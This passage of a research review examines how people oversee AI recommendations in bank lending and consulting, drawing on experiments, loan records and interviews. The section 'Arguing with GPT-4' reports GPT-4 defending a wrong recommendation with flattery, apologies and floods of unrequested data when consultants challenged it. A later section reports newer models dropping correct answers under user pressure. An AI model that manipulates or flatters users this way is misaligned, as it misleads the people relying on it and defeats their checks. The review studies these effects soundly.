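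Chan also randomly assigned participants to receive either a fixed bonus of $0.50 or $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the predictions and, according to Altiorem's summary, 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanations.

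People who were paid for results seem to have avoided the explanations because they did not want to learn that their bonus depended on discrimination, not just to save time. When Chan replaced race and gender in the borrowers' profiles with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even, the difference between the two pay groups almost vanished. It also shrank when he described the explanations as purely financial.

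Other people disapproved of accepting a biased recommendation after choosing not to learn about the bias. Participants could give up a little of their own money to reduce someone else's bonus, and they imposed larger penalties on those who had done this.

A second experiment examined a more innocent reason for ignoring explanations. The AI rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the cause. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the high-risk rating, participants now had a good reason to distrust that rating. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experiment took them through this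 reasoning.

An adviser with soft information is in the same position. If she knows about a customer's severance payment, she needs to know whether the recorded lack of income caused the red light. Chan's result suggests that she may not think to ask, so a bank should probably show the main reasons for each rating automatically and train staff to compare them with what they know. It should also be careful about paying reviewers for repayment alone, which improves their incentive to lend well but can give them a reason not to look for discrimination. The participants were members of the public with a dollar at stake, so the effect could be much larger or smaller among professional loan officers.

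### Explanations in a conversation

Showing the AI's reasons also carries a risk. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people, most with no background in machine learning, judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. ("XAI" stands for explainable AI.) Each participant assessed ten applicants, using 11 facts about each, such as income and loan amount. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer.

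The researchers assigned participants to five groups. One group saw only the recommendation. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including which facts counted most and what change would reverse the result. Two groups received the same explanations through a scripted chat, and in one of these the chat also referred to the reasons participants had given for their first answer. The last group could freely question a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, a language model from 2023.

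The AI was right in 70% of cases. From this and each group's averages, one can work out an approximate catch rate and false override rate:

| What people saw | Average time | Agreed with the AI | Right decisions | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 22 min | 74% | 62% | 30% | 24% |
| Dashboard | 34 min | 86% | 65% | 15% | 14% |
| Scripted chat | 52 min | 89% | 67% | 13% | 10% |
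| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 45 min | 85% | 64% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 62 min | 89% | 63% | 7% | 13% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations overrode fewer of its correct recommendations but also corrected fewer of its wrong ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The differences in how often the groups decided correctly could be due to chance, and every group did worse than the AI alone.

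The most worrying cases are those in which a participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. Participants who saw only the AI's recommendation kept their right answer 57% of the time, while those who used the GPT-4 chatbot kept it 11% of the time. The chatbot users also spent the longest on the task, but they understood which facts most affected the AI's recommendations less well than the other groups given explanations. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

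The result fits the earlier suspicion that a fluent answer from a language model might hide the contradictions that helped microloan evaluators, but does not confirm it, because the experiment did not track whether users overlooked contradictions. The microloan evaluators also had experience, a much fuller file and a more accurate AI. The researchers added the GPT-4 group later and had not preregistered it. A newer model might explain itself better or just be more persuasive.

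Experience may not be enough to protect people from being misled by AI explanations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study in which 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals made worse decisions when the AI gave reasons than when it gave only a recommendation. A bank that adds a chatbot to its loan screen should therefore count how many of the AI's errors its staff correct before and after, since a survey of whether staff find the chatbot helpful would be very little evidence of whether their decisions improved.

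### Who takes the blame

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that when a person and an AI make a bad lending decision together, people shift responsibility towards the human. In four online studies, about 1,800 English-speaking participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague. In some versions, they imagined being that employee. In the story, an internal investigation found the team responsible for an error but did not establish who had caused it.

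Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, on which 100 placed all of it on the employee:

| Error | Employee in the story | Working with an AI | Working with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial information (study 2) | Someone else | about 65 | 51 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
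| Loans beyond customers' means (study 3) | The participant | 59 | 48 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | The participant | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, people assigned the employee more responsibility when the partner was an AI. The seriousness of the error made no clear difference. In the second study, people saw the human as more autonomous (more able to choose freely) than the AI, and this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Nyilasy and colleagues found no support for two other explanations: that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth, and that people think an AI lacks a mind.

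This is some of the psychology one would expect behind a moral crumple zone, and it appears even when people judge themselves. But the scale offered only two parties to blame, so participants could not blame the manager who chose the system or the company that sold it, though they might have deserved most of the blame. The stories were also imaginary and nobody lost a job, so real employees may defend themselves more strongly. None of the four studies was preregistered.

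What a firm calls its AI may matter too. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,200 managers. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents containing errors, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The researchers told some managers that the documents came from an AI tool, others that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex. When the AI was called an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors and placed 9 percentage points less of the accountability on individuals.

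This finding need not contradict Nyilasy and colleagues, who compared an AI partner with a human one, because the managers' experiment also compared two descriptions of an AI. People may hold themselves most responsible when they use a tool, less so when they work with an AI "colleague", and least when they work with another person. If so, a bank that wants careful reviewers should avoid giving its credit model a human name and a job title.

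### Combining people and AI across many experiments

Poor results from people working with an AI were already familiar by the time of these studies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The second difference averaged 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

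People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Losses were typical of decision tasks, while content creation showed more promise. Explanations made no significant difference on average.

The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study and the participants in the study by He and colleagues both fit the pattern, since the AI did better than they did. The microloan evaluators do not, because they improved on the AI's results even though it was better than they were alone. A bank can therefore sensibly start by assuming the meta-analysis applies, but it can change the result by redesigning the task.

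These experiments took place before most firms used language models, and AI has improved greatly since. If the pattern still holds, reviewers will lower accuracy on a larger share of lending decisions as AI improves. But average results from older systems can't establish this for a new one, because people may also learn when not to override a better AI.

### From a simulated loan to a real one

Differences between groups in a simulation are more likely to hold in a bank than the exact percentages. Chan's participants differed only in their pay and in what they could see, so pay probably explains why one group skipped more explanations. The Joint Research Centre's participants accepted 55% of strong recommendations, but that figure is a poor guide to how often loan officers would, because it depends on small rewards, an unfamiliar task and a system the participants had known for only a few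 minutes.

The simulations also left almost no room for soft information. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought their strength was judging a customer's particular situation, but the experiment reduced each customer to six facts. If people add nothing under those conditions, they may also add nothing at a bank whose reviewers see only a short summary.

Short experiments also leave out most of what happens to a reviewer over time. Twelve pairs of applicants are too few to show whether she becomes bored after a month of correct recommendations or improves once she sees which loans default. A loan officer also has different reasons to be careful than an anonymous participant does. She may be more careful if she expects the bank to check whether her refusals differ by nationality, and less careful if she still has forty files left at four o'clock.

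## Experiments with management consultants

The share of mistakes that reviewers catch in a consultant's report is hard to define and even harder to measure. Several recommendations may be defensible, so two competent partners can disagree about whether the report contains a mistake. A consultant who recommends the wrong strategy may also never find out. If a clothing company follows her advice to invest in its children's brand and sales rise by 4%, nobody knows how much they would have risen if it had invested in menswear. A bank that makes a bad loan, by contrast, usually finds out within a few years because the borrower stops paying.

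A consultant who works with a language model is partly checking her own work when she reviews the draft, because she chose the question, supplied the data and edited the answer. A loan officer, by contrast, checks a recommendation that a system produced without her. A partner may read the consultant's report later, but he usually sees only the finished document.

Some parts of a report are much easier to check than others:

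| Part of the report | Is there a right answer? | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A reference or quotation | Yes | Open the source |
| A growth rate | Yes | Recalculate it from the client's data |
| A summary of interviews | Partly | Read the notes and look for what the draft leaves out |
| The main recommendation | Often not | Work through the case separately and compare |

Invented references, like those in the Deloitte reports discussed later, are among the easier AI errors for people to catch. The best-known experiments on the harder parts of oversight come from one firm, Boston Consulting Group (BCG).

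### A new shoe and a clothing company

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2023 experiment with 758 BCG consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants who did not manage others. The researchers gave each consultant one of two tasks and randomly assigned the consultants to three groups. One group had no AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to write instructions for it. The experiment used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's most capable model.

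Every consultant first did a similar task without AI. They had good reason to try hard, because the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted towards their annual bonus, and supervisors heard about the top 20%.

The researchers chose the first task because GPT-4 could do it well from simple instructions. The 385 consultants given this task had to develop a new shoe by answering 18 questions, which asked for work ranging from ten product ideas to a press release. Business school students graded the answers without knowing who had used AI.

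The other task was a case that GPT-4 would get wrong if someone simply pasted in the material. The 373 consultants had to tell the head of a fictional clothing company which of its brands to invest in. They had interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet that looked complete. The interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant, so a careful reader could find the right brand.

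| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe:** quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| **Shoe:** questions answered | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| **Shoe:** time to reach the last question | 84 min | 61 min | 65 min |
| **Clothing:** chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| **Clothing:** time taken | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| **Clothing:** coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

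On the shoe task, GPT-4 made the consultants faster and improved their work, with the largest gains among those who had done worse on the first, unaided task. To check whether polished prose had swayed the student graders, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked footwear design specialists to grade the answers again, and the gains were slightly larger. When specialists judged only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gains were smaller, between 12% and 14%. All these grades are opinions, since nobody made or sold the shoes.

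On the clothing task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand than those without it. Those who also received training did worst, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The consultants with GPT-4 also finished sooner, even though BCG does not reward finishing early. This fits the effort model described earlier, but GPT-4 also speeds up writing, so they may have finished sooner without thinking less.

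The researchers designed this one case to make GPT-4 fail, so the 19-point difference is evidence of what happens when consultants meet such a case without knowing it. It is not an estimate of how often AI harms consulting work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI does well a "jagged technological frontier", because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it. They suspect that good results on one task make people rely too much on the AI in the next. That is plausible, but each consultant did only one of the two main tasks, so the experiment could not test it directly.

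The participants were early in their careers, and partners might have done better. Across the three groups, consultants with a year or less at BCG were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand than those who had been there longer.

### Wrong answers that read well

The coherence scores are the most worrying result for anyone who reviews reports. Graders who didn't know which brand was right scored how clear and persuasive each recommendation was. Without AI, the right recommendations averaged 6.0 and the wrong ones 5.3, so a muddled argument was a weak sign of a mistake. With GPT-4, right and wrong recommendations both averaged about 7, according to a rough calculation from the published estimates.

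A partner who judged these notes by how well they were argued would therefore tend to prefer a wrong note written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it. The exact scores are uncertain because only 105 consultants chose the wrong brand, and about 20 of them worked without AI.

It would be safer for a colleague to work out the answer from the spreadsheet and the interviews before seeing the draft. The experiment allows a rough estimate of how well this would work:

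1. Of 100 notes written with GPT-4, about 35 recommend the wrong brand.
2. A colleague without AI finds the right brand 84.5% of the time, so she disagrees with at least 30 of those 35.
3. She also chooses a wrong brand herself in about 10 of the 65 cases where the note is right, and the two consultants then have to settle the disagreement.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two people's mistakes are unrelated, but the same misleading spreadsheet could lead both to the same error. The check is also time-consuming. The clothing case took 38 minutes without AI, but a real project can take weeks, so a firm could do a separate analysis only for its most important recommendations.

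### Arguing with GPT-4

Many consultants would check a doubtful answer in an easier way, by asking the model about it. A follow-up study published in 2026 examined what happened when BCG consultants did this. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, the same number who had GPT-4 for the clothing case. The task was also the same, and the two research teams overlap. The follow-up almost certainly examines the same conversations more closely, so it does not independently confirm that GPT-4 made consultants less accurate.

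Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that researchers logged 4,339 prompts and focused on 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output. If those 72 were the only ones who tried, about 70% of the consultants never challenged the model. For a firm that relies on staff to check AI output, that would be a bigger problem than GPT-4's arguments in defence of its answers.

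The 72 consultants asked for clarification or justification, checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies and sometimes disagreed outright. According to Walsh, GPT-4's replies changed as the consultants persisted. At first, the replies contained more statistics supporting the original recommendation. When a consultant pushed further, GPT-4 added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. After more questions, the replies combined claims of credibility, further logical arguments and friendly talk of what "we" could achieve.

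The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* notes that the replies also included large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. This extra material may have mattered more than the flattery. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* describes an experiment with nearly 77,000 British participants, in which AI persuaded people mainly through the amount of information it gave them, even when some of it was false.

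Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* reports that GPT-4 escalated in response to all 132 attempts at validation, which is the only figure for how often this happened. Skills4Good AI sells courses on checking AI output, so it has an interest in a dramatic number.

The perfect record may also partly reflect how the researchers classified the replies. They counted displayed calculations as an appeal to credibility and comparisons of data as an appeal to logic, but an honest defence of a right answer would contain both. The replies were harmful because they defended the wrong brand, which a count of persuasive tactics cannot measure.

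Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, makes a related objection. He doubts that the case has a correct answer and says that a business student might also defend his approach against a professor. The first experiment provides some evidence against this, because 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the answer that BCG's graders considered correct. But the consultants all worked for the same firm, and no real company tested the advice.

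### Whether human review fails in general

Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". The study doesn't support a claim that broad, because it examined only one kind of review, in which people question a model about its own answer, and only one case, which the researchers had designed to mislead the model. It did not compare these consultants with others who checked the answer against the interviews.

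About 65% of the consultants with GPT-4 chose the right brand. If GPT-4 recommended the wrong brand to nearly all of them, then about the same share caught the error, compared with 30% or less in the simulated loan experiment by He and colleagues. The consultants had more expertise, a more complete file and more at stake than the participants in that experiment. They still did worse than colleagues who had no AI, so their review reduced the damage from GPT-4's error but did not eliminate it.

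The study gives companies good reason not to count a conversation with the model as a check. The researchers advise employees to verify facts outside the chat, learn to recognise the model's persuasive tactics and ask it for neutral, academic answers. They also recommend "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. Stackpole adds that companies should redesign their workflows to keep room for human judgment.

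Checking outside the chat is the strongest of these suggestions, since the interviews contained the information GPT-4's answer had missed. A judge agent is cheap enough to run on every report, but it could misread the spreadsheet as the first model did. Recognising a tactic helps less, because a consultant who notices flattery in a reply still has to find out which brand is right.

### Data science without the expertise

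The consultants in the clothing case could have solved it themselves, but in another BCG experiment, consultants used AI for work that most of them did not know how to do. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton* that in March and April 2024, consultants tried two of three data-science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. One group had GPT-4 through ChatGPT and training in using it for technical problems. The others had training in using Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help with them but would get them wrong on its own.

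For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI. The table gives each group's distance from the data scientists' average, in percentage points:

| Task | Consultants without AI | Consultants with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and combining sales data in Python | 63 below | 14 below |
| Correcting and interpreting statistics | 32 below | 12 below |
| Building a model to predict football results | 43 below | 26 below |

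ChatGPT helped most with coding. BCG reports that consultants who had never written code reached 84% of the data scientists' score with ChatGPT, compared with 29% without it. But the coding score counts how many of ten steps a person got right, and all ten must be right to give a client a reliable list of its five best customers. Of the 167 consultants with ChatGPT who submitted work on this task, only five had a perfect score, and none of those without it did.

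The consultants could spot some bad output because most had cleaned data with no-code tools before. BCG warns that people without this background may not notice obvious errors. The football task was harder to supervise. ChatGPT was likely to misunderstand the goal if someone pasted in the whole task, and BCG found that consultants with the tool were more likely to be misled on this task. On average, they still came closer to the data scientists' results than consultants without it.

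Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without AI, and the experiment found no lasting gain in skill. The consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others, and BCG adds that people who had done the coding task scored no better than people who had not.

BCG points out that participants spent only 90 minutes on a task and did not know they would be tested, so practice or a reason to learn might have changed this result. A five-question test could also miss a small improvement. Most participants had little data-science skill to lose, so this was not deskilling.

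Using ChatGPT also made the consultants worse at judging its limits. Wiles and colleagues asked them how likely GPT-4 was to solve several problems, such as finding the best next move in a game of noughts and crosses. For each of the four problems GPT-4 could not solve, consultants who had used ChatGPT rated its chances 5 to 10 points higher than those who had not. This overconfidence did not clearly hurt their work, since people who were overconfident from the start still gained a great deal from ChatGPT.

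Of the 986 consultants assigned to a group, 487 finished two tasks and were included in the analysis. Dropout rates were similar in both groups, so the comparison is probably fair, but the people who stayed may have been keener on the technology than their colleagues. Several of the researchers worked for BCG and one for OpenAI, and BCG paid Wiles as a consultant during the experiment.

The generalists in the experiment could do much of data scientists' work with AI, but they had not gained the competence to oversee it. The experiment therefore does not show that a firm needs fewer data scientists. Wiles and colleagues suggest that teams include someone with a deep understanding of data science to evaluate the output, and BCG recommends regular reviews and easy access to an expert. Those experts have to learn the subject somewhere, which is one reason junior hiring in consulting matters for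 oversight as well as for jobs.

### What better models change

All of these results come from versions of GPT-4 released in 2023 and 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiments with a current model. Some of the findings depend on what GPT-4 could not do, so they may no longer hold.

The 19-point loss on the clothing case is the result most likely to be out of date. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect the frontier to move, and a current model may well connect the interviews with the spreadsheet. If it did, consultants who followed its recommendation would do better than those who worked alone. The results on the data-science tasks may also be out of date, because the researchers designed those tasks around GPT-4's weaknesses.

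How a model responds to a challenge depends on its training, and newer models may have the opposite fault. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested how models changed their positions over several rounds of argument and found a trend towards sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, in newer models. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, gave up correct answers when someone argued for false ones. It still gave wrong answers when the researchers later asked the same questions without the arguments.

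A model that changes its answers too easily when challenged is as poor a check for a consultant as one that never changes them. If she wrongly suspects an error, her challenge may lead the model to drop a correct answer, and she may take the change as confirmation that she was right. The advice to check answers outside the conversation therefore applies in both cases.

The finding about coherence should also hold for better models, because they write at least as well as GPT-4 did. They may make mistakes less often, but those mistakes will be no easier for a partner to spot from the quality of the argument.

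The result on learning depends more on people than on the model. A consultant who lets AI write her code for 90 minutes has little reason to learn Python, and she would have even less with a better model. If that model can do the whole task alone, her main job will be to check its code, a skill she will need to have learned some other way.

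## Loan records and interviews from working lenders

A lender's records can cover a year of ordinary work, including days when an officer has fallen behind on approvals or meets a borrower from her home province. Interviews can show what staff believe about the system they use, which records and experiments usually don't capture. Records and interviews are both weaker than experiments at separating causes.

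### A lender that brought people back

Chen and colleagues studied a company in Zhejiang province, China, that lends to small business owners. From 2016 to 2020, its loan officers decided every application. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system decided every application without human involvement. Since then, the AI has made a recommendation and a loan officer has made the decision.

The company had two reasons for bringing people back. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset high risk with higher rates. Competition had also increased, and the company wanted to reach a wider range of small businesses, including those for which soft information probably matters more. It hired experienced officers from other financial institutions rather than the people who had decided its loans before 2021, which suggests that a lender that stops using human judgment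 may later have to hire it from outside.

An application now goes through four steps:

1. A customer officer helps the applicant with the form and collects information such as the business's accounts.
2. The AI combines this with more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the central bank's credit registry. It recommends approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term, which it suggests even when it recommends refusal.
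3. The company assigns the application at random to a loan officer. She meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about half an hour and asks about anything unclear.
4. She decides whether to lend and on what terms, then writes down her reasons and what she learned in the meeting.

This officer is much better placed than the German front-desk adviser with a red light on his screen, because she can overturn a refusal, has time to look into it, and can question the borrower.

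### Estimating what the officers added

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were more generous than the AI in every respect:

| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 17 months | 25 months |

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. The officers could have overturned a much smaller share of all its refusals, but nobody can calculate that share because privacy law stops the company from keeping data on applicants it rejects.

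To measure what the officers contributed, the researchers compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. Profit here is the present value of the borrower's payments minus the amount lent:

added value (%) = 100 × (profit on the officer's terms − estimated profit on the AI's terms) ÷ amount borrowed

One loan from the study shows how this works:

1. The AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest. The officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%.
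2. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan in January and had repaid it by mid-December. The company made a profit of 5,933 yuan.
3. The AI's credit line was half as large, so the researchers assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much, 50,000 yuan, and repaid it on the same schedule. At the AI's interest rate, the profit would have been 3,491 yuan.
4. The difference is 2,442 yuan, so the officer's added value is 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

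The company made an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. By the formula, the officers added an average of 0.209%, or 209 yuan for every 100,000 borrowed, but this varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6,200 yuan per 100,000. According to Chen and colleagues, the officers added value on 57% of the loans, so they reduced it on about 43%. Their worst decisions lost more than their best ones gained, with results ranging from a loss of about 23,600 yuan per 100,000 to a gain of 11,400, even after the researchers capped the extreme values.

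### An average that depends on its assumptions

The example loan also shows how sensitive the average is to assumptions. The company earned 5.9% on the money it lent under the officer's terms, but would have earned 7.0% under the AI's terms. The officer's added value is positive only if one assumes that the AI's smaller credit line would have halved the borrowing. But the borrower drew exactly 100,000 yuan, which the AI's credit line would also have allowed. If he had drawn the same amount at the AI's interest rate, the company would have made about 6,980 yuan, and the officer's added value would have been −1.05%.

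The researchers defend their assumption by showing that people with larger credit lines borrowed more, almost in proportion. That is reasonable evidence, though officers may also give larger lines to people who plan to borrow more. The error could also go the other way, because some borrowers would have refused the AI's higher rate and gone to a competitor, and the company would have earned nothing from them.

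Loans that the AI would have refused pose another problem. The researchers assume that the company would have lent the money to somebody else at the previous month's average rate, but they still use the actual borrower's repayments. The results therefore leave out any benefit from avoiding borrowers who pay late. About 16% of the borrowers fell more than ten days behind at some point. This omission probably distorts the results less than the assumption about borrowing, because the company eventually recovers nearly all the principal, partly by pressuring borrowers through their relatives and business associates.

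It is therefore uncertain whether the officers made the company any money on average. The study is more useful for comparing different kinds of loan, because many of these errors should affect them in similar ways.

### What helped and what hurt

The table shows how much each factor changed the officers' added value, in yuan per 100,000 borrowed. The estimates control for the month, the borrower's industry and which officer made the decision.

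| Factor | Share of loans | Change in added value |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft information in the officer's notes** | | |
| Support from the borrower's family | 13% | +460 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +440 |
| Long comment | 25% | +366 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +219 |
| Prospects of the business | 14% | +215 |
| **Personal ties and pressure** | | |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −998 |
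| Officer behind on approvals that day | 41% | −700 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | 13% | −596 |
| **Signs of algorithm aversion** | | |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1,465 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | −481 |
| **Signs of fatigue** | | |
| Half-days around a public holiday | 5% | −385 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 26% | −233 |

Soft information raised added value by 3.5% to 7.5% of a standard deviation. Personal ties and pressure lowered it by 9.7% to 16.2% of a standard deviation, and the signs of aversion and fatigue lowered it by 3.8% to 23.8%.

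The notes give examples of soft information. One officer wrote that a client's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because he was renovating the family home, and that the work was now finished. Such details may be less useful outside China. China has no personal bankruptcy, and a lender that contacts relatives when a borrower falls behind can expect more help from the family than a German bank could. Relying on family support also disadvantages borrowers whose children are poor.

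A lender could automate part of this work. The researchers had assistants sort 2,000 comments by topic, then trained a language model to sort the rest. If a lender fed such comments into its credit model, the officer's main contribution would be getting borrowers to explain themselves and judging whether to believe them.

The home-province result is probably the most convincing of the negative ones. The company assigns applications at random, so whether an officer and a borrower come from the same province is largely chance. When they did, the officer's added value fell by about 1,000 yuan per 100,000. This suggests favouritism, because added value should have risen if officers had used the shared background to learn more about the borrower.

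The company created some of the pressure itself by putting up a large screen in the meeting room that showed each officer's approvals in real time. An officer counted as behind if she had approved fewer loans so far that day than was typical for the same period in the previous week. The problem in the remote areas is different. Loan officers are supposed to visit customer officers to check that they do not misrepresent applicants, but they probably visit hard-to-reach places less often.

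The evidence for algorithm aversion is weaker. The researchers could not observe aversion directly, though one officer told them that ten years of experience gave the officers "better judgement than the model". They instead looked for loans on which the AI should have had an advantage, such as those to people who also owed money elsewhere. But these borrowers may simply be less profitable. An officer who lends twice as much as the AI would have doubles the company's gain or loss on the loan, so her added value would look worse in any unprofitable group, however much she trusted the AI. Asking for documents is also an odd sign of aversion, since an officer who checks the originals may be doing what a supervisor would want. The effect of asking for documents was no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all the factors together.

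The twelve factors, along with the month, industry and officer, account for only about 3% of the variation in added value. A lender can use the factors to see which working conditions to change, but they would barely help it predict which of an officer's decisions will turn out badly.

### A new way of evaluating officers

None of the randomised lending studies varied how a lender rewarded its staff. The company in Zhejiang changed how it rewarded its loan officers, but for all of them at once. Until mid-2024 it had no formal policy for evaluating them, and they may have concentrated on approving as many loans as possible. From 1 July, it gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans she had approved over the previous 12 months.

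| Factor (yuan per 100,000 borrowed) | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the borrower's family | +204 | +787 |
| Prospects of the business | +22 | +466 |
| Same province | −1,569 | −306 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | −884 | −203 |
| Officer behind on approvals | −597 | −937 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1,324 | −1,718 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | −353 | −737 |
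| Busiest hours of the day | about 0 | −603 |

Once their pay depended more on the quality of their decisions, the officers seem to have used soft information better and favoured people from their own province less. But falling behind and working through busy hours did more harm than before, probably because half of the evaluation still depended on the number of approvals, so the officers had to be more careful without slowing down. Chen and colleagues also suggest that officers relied less on the AI after the change. An officer who believes she judges loans better than the AI will naturally depart from it more when the result matters to her.

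The new policy may not explain all of the changes. At about the same time, the company separated the loan officers' department from the one that brings in applications, which had focused mainly on volume. The officers were also gaining experience with the AI. The researchers left out loans that borrowers had not finished repaying, and these probably came more often from the second half of the year. The comparison shows only which kinds of loan the officers handled better or worse, and does not establish that they earned the company more after July than before.

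A lender that copied the policy would probably benefit from lowering the approval target at the same time, or at least taking down the screen.

### Reading the file and phoning the borrower

Liu studied more than 30,000 small-business loans that another Chinese lender made between 2011 and 2015, before its officers had any algorithm to help them. All borrowers paid about the same interest rate, so the officers mainly decided how much to lend. They had a file of 70 facts about each borrower and could phone the borrower, relatives or co-workers, which they did in about half of the cases.

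Liu trained a machine-learning model to predict repayment from the file alone. He then redistributed the loan sizes that officers had approved each month, giving the largest loans to the borrowers the model rated safest, but never more than they had asked for. He estimated that this would have increased the lender's profit by at least 38%, even though the model had no information from the phone calls. This figure is hypothetical, like the AI's profit in Zhejiang, because nobody received the redistributed loans.

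The officers fell behind the model in two ways. After Liu split the facts in the file into separate categories, 147 variables helped predict repayment, but individual officers used only 25 to 56. They also tended to weigh each fact separately, whereas the model could account for combinations, such as a level of education that matters more in one industry than another.

The officers also overreacted to striking bad news, such as a very large drop in cash flow, by cutting borrowers' loans more than the risk justified. Borrowers with such news did default more often. Among those who defaulted, 28% had at least one figure in the worst 5% of its kind, compared with 16% of those who did not default.

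The same figures also led officers to investigate. Liu measured soft information as the part of an officer's decision that the file could not explain. This would include the officer's mood and guesses as well as anything the officer had learned, but it strongly predicted how loans turned out, so much of it must have been real information. It played a larger part when the file contained something striking. A call about a sudden drop in cash flow can completely change an officer's view of a borrower, which a call about an ordinary month is unlikely to do.

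The results from Zhejiang fit this pattern. Officers there added more value when their notes explained a lawsuit or an unusual cash flow, and less when they asked for documents that the AI had already processed. An officer therefore probably helps most by asking the borrower about something odd in the file, and least by reworking figures that a model can handle better.

### Several people, and nobody who sees the whole process

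Interviews can cover what nobody thought to put in loan records. Züger and colleagues interviewed 19 people, ten of whom worked at German lenders in jobs ranging from management to IT. The others included debt counsellors, lawyers, researchers and representatives of Schufa and BaFin. The team used the interviews and a roundtable of 13 experts to map who does what in the lending process, and revised the map as they learned more.

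Oversight involves more people than the single reviewer the researchers had expected to find. Advisers and risk analysts work within rules that managers choose and IT staff build into the system, and auditors check the process from time to time. People who apply online also become part of the process, because there may be nobody to notice if they type their income into the wrong field.

HIIG reports that no person or institution had a complete overview of this process. An adviser may know that the form cannot handle severance payments but not who can change it, while the IT department could change it but never hears about the problem. Züger and colleagues recommend that banks appoint someone to oversee the whole process and pass on such knowledge.

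Managers knew that most of the systems followed fixed rules, but some staff were unsure whether they were using rules or AI. Even experts involved in lending sometimes greatly overestimated what the systems could do. HIIG warns that staff who misunderstand a system may accept its recommendations too readily or doubt them too much. For example, an adviser who thinks the system learns from past customers may assume that it already accounts for parental leave. If he knew that it only followed fixed rules, he could ask whether any of them covered parental leave. Because most of the systems were rule-based, the interview findings may not apply to staff who work with a system that uses 20,000 variables.

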